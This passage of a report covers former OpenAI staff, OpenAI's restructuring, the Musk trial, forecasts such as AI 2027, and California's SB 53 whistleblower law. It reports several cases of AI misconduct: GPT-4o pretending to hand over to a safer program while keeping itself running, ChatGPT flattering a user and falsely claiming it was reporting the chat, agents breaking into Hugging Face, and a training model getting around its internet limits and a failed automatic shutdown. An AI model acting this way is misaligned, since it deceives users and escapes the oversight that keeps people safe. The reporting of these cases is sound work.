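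Goldman counted nine former OpenAI employees among the letter's signatories: Scott Aaronson, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. A tenth, Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, is listed first. Most of the others were law professors, economists and representatives of nonprofit groups. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed.

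The signatories based their legal argument on the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to serve this purpose. Under a 1991 Delaware decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it and can't lawfully approve an action that clearly threatens it. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI company was such a threat, because that control was the nonprofit's best means of achieving its purpose.

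They argued that a fair price wouldn't solve the problem because the nonprofit couldn't buy the same influence anywhere else. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity controlling the Manhattan Project in 1943 and selling it to a company to fund other good works. A separate coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had focused on whether the nonprofit would receive fair value for its assets.

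The argument's strength depends mostly on whether the nonprofit could serve its purpose better by giving up control. OpenAI could say that investors wouldn't fund it if the nonprofit kept control, and that even complete control of a company that has fallen behind would give the nonprofit little influence over AGI.

In reply, the signatories doubted that humanity would be better off if OpenAI beat its competitors, citing its hurried safety tests and its exit agreements. They also accused OpenAI of breaking its 20% compute pledge, but the accusation is hard to prove because the pledge was vaguely worded.

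Their better reply was that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its finances required ending nonprofit control. Investors had complained about the unfamiliar profit caps, which OpenAI could remove while leaving the nonprofit in control.

A more awkward objection is that the nonprofit's control had already failed a serious test when its board couldn't keep Altman out. The signatories accepted that the existing safeguards hadn't been enough to stop management from trying to remove them. They asked the attorneys general to ensure that most board members had no financial interest in the company, and that the board had the staff, budget and information to oversee a business then worth $300 billion. They also sent 13 questions for OpenAI to answer.

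OpenAI told Goldman that the restructuring would strengthen the nonprofit and that the public would benefit more broadly from AI. It said again that some of these former employees worked at Anthropic. The organisers replied that none of the letter's former OpenAI signatories worked there.

### The revised plan of May 2025

On 5 May, twelve days after the letter's publication, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. It still planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and remove the profit caps. In a letter quoted by Lawfare, Altman wrote that in 2015 the founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish their mission.

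OpenAI justified removing the caps by arguing that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many. This argument isn't very convincing. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will never reach the caps, so they lose nothing if the caps stay. The caps matter only if one company makes enormous profits, which is the situation they were designed for.

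Hedley and four other organisers of the letter welcomed the change but told the attorneys general that "control" could mean much less than before. They updated their assessment of the six safeguards:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
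| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer project | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Shareholders can usually elect and remove directors, but they don't manage the company. If the nonprofit elects a director who puts revenue ahead of the mission, it can replace her, but the new director has the same legal duty to balance profit and public benefit and may make the same decision. The organisers also noted that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a public benefit corporation's mission in Delaware, more than a decade after the state first allowed such companies.

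They asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the new company's founding document that put the mission above shareholders' interests. They also wanted the nonprofit to have real powers, including the power to fire executives and directors, or another independent way to enforce the mission.

Ten days after its announcement, OpenAI wrote to Bonta about the California nonprofits' petition. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

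### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions on safety and control:

- On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
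- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.
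- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The October terms are considerably stronger than the December plan. If tests showed that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a delay would cost the company $2 billion, the December plan would have required directors to weigh that money against the public benefit. Under the October terms, they can't consider the money, and the committee can stop the release even if the directors disagree.

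But the mission takes priority only on safety and security. If the company wanted to sell its best model exclusively to one very rich customer, its directors could probably treat this as a commercial question, although Campbell's team at OpenAI worried about power in too few hands. The restructuring also removed the profit caps. In exchange, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, which SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) values at $130 billion at the time.

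The conditions also rely on people who may be reluctant to enforce them. At first, nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so most directors were overseeing themselves. Jennings required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including Kolter, within a year. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but only if they find out. If managers told the board that a dangerous release was safe, an employee might be the only person able to correct them.

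### Former staff at the 2026 trial

Musk still wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. The trial began in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Early on, according to ABC News, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", which left little room for former safety staff to make their main argument.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell on 7 May. She described OpenAI's shift from research to products and the GPT-4 release in India that Kokotajlo had complained about in 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she accepted under cross-examination that significant funding had probably been necessary. This helped OpenAI, whose main defence of its for-profit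 arm was that it couldn't have paid for its research any other way.

Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. Russell, who had signed the letter to the attorneys general, was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) judged that he explained the dangers of a race to AGI well but didn't show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

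Joshua Achiam, another safety-minded witness, gave testimony that made Musk look worse. Achiam had criticised the Right to Warn letter and was now OpenAI's chief futurist. He described a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively in case another company reached it first, and Achiam challenged the rushed timeline, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. If his account is right, Musk had once wanted to rush AGI development himself, though he was now asking the court to protect OpenAI's mission.

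On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed his federal complaint in August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew or should have known about the conduct by August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he knew or should have known by August 2022.

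The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about these time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). So they didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and neither Campbell's testimony nor the arguments in the former employees' brief affected the result. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where civil appeals usually take a year or more. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained unresolved.

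His delay doesn't count against the attorneys general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, but he is unlikely to challenge a restructuring he accepted unless OpenAI breaks their agreement.

### How much credit former staff deserve

Former staff were at most a modest part of the reason OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and kept its nonprofit in control. Four days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had let Musk's main claims go to trial. The California coalition had petitioned Bonta in April, and Jennings had already taken part in the court case. OpenAI credited civic leaders and the attorneys general, but it had an obvious reason not to credit Musk, so its account doesn't settle why it changed the plan. Even on the former staff's own letter, most of the signatures came from other people, including several Nobel laureates.

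The case that former staff had some influence on the safety terms is stronger. Musk wanted the restructuring undone, Altman removed and as much as $150 billion in damages, and the California coalition focused on the value of the nonprofit's assets. Hedley and the other organisers of the letter had asked for a duty to put the mission first and for power over the company's directors. The October terms include that power and a version of the duty limited to safety and security. But lawyers protecting a charity whose purpose is safe AGI might well have thought of these conditions themselves.

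Former staff also made it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the whole dispute as commercial rivalry. OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025. A year later Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk owned a competing AI company, so the accusation was at least plausible. It would have made little sense against Hilton or Kokotajlo, who had no AI company to promote and were asking for the same nonprofit control that OpenAI had once cited to recruit staff.

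## Essays, forecasts and organisations founded by former staff

Former staff could also publish arguments based on public information, which their confidentiality agreements didn't cover. The four who drew the most attention this way were Leopold Aschenbrenner, an alignment researcher; Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance; Steven Adler, who had led product safety; and David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports that OpenAI published with new models.

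### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay on 4 June 2024, the day the Right to Warn letter came out and about two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He wrote that he based the essay on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

Aschenbrenner's main forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) was that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He based it on two trends. The computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing a similar gain. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about ten each year and 10,000 over four years. He also counted on "unhobbling", meaning changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work by itself. He expected all this to produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which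 he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He thought hundreds of millions of AIs doing AI research could then make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The comparison with schoolchildren is a weak point, because a model can beat a student in an exam and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. Both trends could also continue while each further tenfold increase produced less improvement.

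The essay's political forecast was more unusual. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running the development of AGI. This didn't have to mean nationalisation. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture. He gave several reasons:

- No private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them.
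- A chief executive shouldn't have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.
- Competing companies would struggle to agree to slow down for safety, while a single project with a lead could spend some of it on safety work.
- Only a government could stop hostile states from building or stealing the same technology.

He described this as a prediction and not a recommendation, but he also called the government project the only sane option available.

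One critic replied, in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, that most military technologies aren't comparable to the atomic bomb. The critic argued that a government can keep a technology from its rival only if making it involves a hard step that the rival can't copy. The software that companies build around AI models doesn't involve such a step, according to the critic, because a few engineers at the critic's own startup had built an effective version in a few months.

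Aschenbrenner's essay gained a following among investors, researchers and policymakers, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. This is the closest thing to a visible effect on policy, but it's hard to say how much Aschenbrenner contributed to it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of AI laboratories, credits him with bringing the idea to a wide audience, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing it for years.

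*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his forecasts, rates those about computing and energy as much more convincing than those about politics. He had expected the government to tighten security around AI, for example, but it had loosened export controls. He had also expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials openly discussing a Manhattan Project. Instead, in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump had six companies promise to "self-police".

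Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in his predictions. Within three weeks of publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. The fund peaked at $45 billion. In July 2026 it had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares because it had borrowed heavily to buy them and prices fell, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

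He was no more cautious that November, when he predicted in a letter to investors that Anthropic's model Claude would do 95% of the company's research work by November 2027, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. He also wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade". His fund owned a stake in Anthropic, so his forecasts may be partly a sales pitch, though he lost a great deal of money by acting on them.

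### "AI 2027" and its authors' grades

Kokotajlo published "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025 with the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, backed by separate technical forecasts of timelines, computing power and security. Kokotajlo was the only one of the five who had worked at OpenAI.

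In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, an AI system that does a top engineer's programming faster and more cheaply. The company runs huge numbers of copies, which speed up research on the next system. China steals one of the models. By autumn, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the press.

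A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using the system, knowing that China is only months behind. In one ending, the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a safer system, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. The authors said they weren't recommending the second ending either.

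The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers, because 2027 was roughly the year its authors considered most likely for AGI, not their average expectation. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected AGI later.

The blogger titotal published the most detailed technical criticism in June 2025. He focused on the model used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. It extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months (6 ÷ 0.1). Under this model, AI can therefore do tasks of any length within five years, almost regardless of how good it is at the start. Titotal argued that the data didn't justify a curve with this property.

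The authors accepted some of his points and corrected their model. They defended the general shape of the curve by arguing that someone who can manage a five-year project probably doesn't need a new skill to manage a ten-year one. That's a reasonable argument for expecting the trend to speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when.

In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They concluded that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. They had expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%.

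At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder would become about 35, putting the superhuman coder in early 2028. This calculation is crude because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters had a reason to grade their own work generously, but they had published enough numbers for others to check it. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than before, and in April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again.

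In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which is the main argument for the race the scenario warns about. No American law or executive order has followed from the scenario.

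Kokotajlo also made more conventional proposals. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of most AI regulation, wrote an article in Time. Although they disagreed about regulation, they both asked for more transparency from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Ball spent several months in the White House the next year and helped write the administration's AI plan, which didn't include whistleblower protection.

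### Adler on what OpenAI could prove

Fortune (2025) reported that Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and, when he announced his departure in January 2025, described the race to AGI as a risky gamble. He then started a newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, in which he mostly compared OpenAI's claims with the results of his own small tests of its products.

In one test, he told GPT-4o to act as software that scuba divers relied on for their safety, and gave it the chance to hand over to a safer program. Depending on how he described the choice, the model only pretended to switch and kept itself running 18% to 72% of the time. The wide range suggests that the wording mattered a great deal, and a model playing a part may not behave the same way in real use.

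Adler later analysed the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. Adler got the full transcript and applied tests that OpenAI had helped to develop. In a sample of 200 of the chatbot's messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI's staff, which it could not do.

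In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems connected with ChatGPT and would therefore allow erotica for verified adults that December. Adler replied in an essay for The New York Times. He recalled that in 2021 his team had found many users steering the AI in one customer's role-playing game into sexual content, some of it involving children or violence. He wrote that if OpenAI had fixed the mental health problem, it should publish the figures regularly so that people could see whether the problem was shrinking.

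The day before, OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations that showed explicit signs of planning suicide. Adler pointed out that the company hadn't given numbers for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether things had improved.

Adler had left almost a year before Altman's announcement, so he couldn't know what OpenAI had changed since, but his request for evidence didn't depend on inside knowledge. OpenAI missed its December date and said it needed to get better at identifying minors, which leaves unclear whether Adler influenced the delay. California's governor had signed the state's law on companion chatbots two weeks before the essay, so the essay can't have prompted it.

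Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist, announced in the same newspaper in February 2026 that she was resigning over advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that the promises wouldn't last, because users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and the company now had a financial reason to exploit it. Like Adler, she wrote about harm from a current product, not about AGI.

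### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October.

OpenAI follows a method it calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported his view that "the time for trial and error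 is over".

Robinson based his case on incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed. The company improved its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* that a monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have. Robinson added that Anthropic had also switched off safeguards by mistake, so he wasn't blaming OpenAI as an unusually careless company.

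He asked AI companies to hire people with safety expertise from other fields, since he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that he also said companies need new science that shows whether models will behave well when nobody is watching, and that they should have it before building significantly more capable ones.

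Engineers plan for mistakes at a nuclear plant years before anyone makes them, so that if a technician leaves a valve open, another barrier contains the damage. In Robinson's second incident, OpenAI had a monitor and an automatic shutdown, but the shutdown didn't work and the company had to rely on a person reading the alert in time.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because aviation and nuclear power became safe partly by learning from accidents that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* noted. Robinson answered that an irreversible loss of control over AI would leave no second attempt. This is a good answer if such a loss is possible soon, and he cited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who had recently joined the company's board, as someone who thinks it is.

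Both incidents happened during testing or training, before OpenAI had released the systems involved, so slower public releases alone wouldn't have prevented them. The incidents are better evidence for his complaint that there were too few layers of protection.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. The changes he listed were stronger security in research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and real-time monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

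The pauses are the best part of this reply, because a company that stops training before it has a fix isn't relying only on trial and error. The rest lists improvements made after something went wrong, which is what Robinson had described. Pusateri didn't address the lack of staff from other safety-critical industries.

Robinson admitted that he had hired a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak was his alone. He conceded that he might have stayed and fought for change, but said his colleagues were too busy with launches to consider anything large. He wanted stronger incentives for safety from outside the company. Earlier that week, the companies had promised to police themselves, so his essay came too late to influence that promise. A new White House task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, according to Globes, so any influence the essay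 has on those recommendations wouldn't show before 2027.

### Racing or slowing down

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both thought that AGI could arrive within a few years, that AI would then speed up its own development, that the companies' security was far too weak, and that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people. William Saunders gave the Senate a more cautious forecast.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about what to do if China is close behind. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a clear lead and then use some of it for safety. He imagined a hard case in which ambiguous test results suggest delaying the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports show that China has stolen the current model. He didn't say what the government should do then, only that it would need a serious chain of command. AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts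 a committee in nearly the same position, and in its worse ending the members carry on because they're afraid of losing.

Aschenbrenner was more confident than the others that a government that had spent years racing would give up part of its lead, partly because he considered alignment solvable. Adler thought that rivals that cut corners would put pressure on a laboratory that wanted to be careful. Robinson's condition is the hardest to reconcile with a race, because it would hold back much more capable models until the science was ready, whatever anyone else was doing. The split doesn't follow their former jobs, since Aschenbrenner and Saunders worked on the same alignment team and wanted very different things from the government.

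Aschenbrenner expected researchers on the government project to work in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. An employee there who leaked a memo, like the whistleblower in "AI 2027", would probably be committing a crime.

### Organisations

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, after he left OpenAI. It produced "AI 2027" and maintains the forecasts behind it. It also runs exercises in which participants play companies, governments and AI systems in a crisis similar to the one in "AI 2027".

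Miles Brundage, who led policy work at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It develops standards for outside audits of the leading AI companies and argues that such audits should be routine, but doesn't plan to carry them out itself. It proposes that auditors examine a company's security and internal decisions as well as test its finished models.

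Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Jacob Hilton later joined it. METR, led by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, began as a team there and has since investigated the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's worst failures. Jan Leike joined Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

People from outside OpenAI started the main groups that advise AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, runs a service called Third Opinion for employees who aren't sure whether something they have seen is dangerous. An employee sends an anonymous question without confidential details, and the group finds independent experts to answer it. She might ask how worrying it would be if a developer skipped a certain kind of test for biological weapons risk, without naming her company or its model.

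Psst, another nonprofit, offers an encrypted safe where technology workers can leave information. Its lawyers can look for other people with similar concerns, so that a worker doesn't have to come forward alone. Both services help most before anyone has disclosed anything. They're less useful to someone who can't explain a concern without giving details, because a question specific enough for an expert to answer may already break a confidentiality agreement.

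## State and European law on AI whistleblowers

Former staff can write from public information without a whistleblower law, but someone who wants to give the government confidential test results needs one, because her employer could otherwise dismiss or sue her. California's legislature passed a bill to protect such people in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and a narrower law took effect in January 2026. New York has a broader law that covers every industry. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have been protected since August 2026.

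### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test for severe dangers and hire outside auditors. Its whistleblower clause would also have barred developers from silencing or punishing an employee who reported a dangerous model to the state's attorney general or Labor Commissioner.

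The whistleblower clause in California's *SB 1047* required only that an employee have reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Critical harm roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. This addressed the Right to Warn letter's complaint that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity. The clause also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it applied to all of a developer's models, even those too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

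On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He argued that the federal government should regulate dangers such as biological weapons, and that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). He said the company supported three federal bills, on the US AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education. He didn't mention the whistleblower clause, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI objected to it.

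William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that staff would be the first to know if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe, and that the federal measures OpenAI preferred didn't protect those staff. They also pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer couldn't avoid it by leaving the state.

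They praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they thought carefully balanced whistleblower protection with companies' intellectual property. Both had signed the Right to Warn letter, which also asked companies not to punish staff who went public. They accepted much less protection from a law, perhaps because they thought it was all they could get.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Jan Leike and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. Lawrence Lessig, Kokotajlo's lawyer, had backed the bill the week before. The passages Axios quotes from the statement concern testing and safeguards,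 so the statement is weaker evidence of support for the whistleblower clause than the letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting, but he didn't mention whistleblowers.

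His main objection hardly applied to the whistleblower clause, since an employee of a large developer could have reported concerns about a small model too. But a California governor can't strike one clause from a bill of this kind, so his veto blocked the protection along with the rest of the bill.

### Who can report what under SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on the most advanced AI models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two others. Its June 2025 report recommended protection for whistleblowers. Li was sceptical that AI threatened humanity, so support for protecting whistleblowers like Saunders was not limited to people who shared his fears.

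Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The draft of 27 March covered only two subjects, a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. The whistleblower clause was one of the first parts of SB 1047 that Wiener tried to revive, and he added transparency rules later. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

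California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without announcing it.

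Only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. This means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of one of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
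- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law clearly covers a researcher who tests models for biological weapons risk, but it doesn't cover a sales engineer who happens to see her results, even if he understands them. LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to safety are probably covered, and that a broad reading could include everyone in information security, because they protect the model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is right, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they speak.

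She also has to judge how bad the danger is. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

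- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some very serious dangers. A researcher might find that criminals could use her company's model to shut down hospitals and kill hundreds of people. She could report this as a catastrophic risk if the model would plan and run the attack by itself but not, as LawAI points out, if the criminals would direct each step, however many people would die. The single-incident rule would also exclude a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves over a year, because each case would be a separate incident.

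The law protects a covered employee who takes a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist, even when the danger is imminent. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress, so a current employee who wrote to a senator, as Saunders did, would be taking a risk.

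Her report may not lead to anything, either. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken a law, and that no federal agency has established that such risks fall within its powers.

### A wider right to report broken promises

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already let any employee report illegal conduct. SB 53 created new legal duties for AI developers, which gave all their employees, covered or not, more violations to report.

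California law now requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If OpenAI released a model without running a safety test it had promised in its framework, any OpenAI employee in California could report the violation to the attorney general, who could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

Staff can also report a company for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or for failing to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days. LawAI considers this wider right the law's major success.

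A developer can still weaken the promises in its framework before it breaks them. It must publish the changed framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but after that its staff can hold it only to the new version. It also has a defence for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### The anonymous channel and the courts

Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not share it or the response with that director.

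This channel is better than the phone line that Saunders had criticised, but the company doesn't have to send the reports to anyone outside, which he wanted it to do. LawAI also notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report. This may not be hard if only 20 people could have used the channel and only three of them worked on the model in question.

The channel is open to anyone who reports in good faith, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if the employee also had reasonable cause for her belief. A researcher who honestly misread a test could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

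A whistleblower can sue if the company retaliates. If it dismisses a tester a month after she writes to the attorney general, for example, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

A judge can grant a dismissed employee a temporary order against the company before her case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her lawyers. These powers are useful because a large company can otherwise outlast an employee who has no salary.

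The state Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from the threat of a lawsuit.

### The amendments of September 2025

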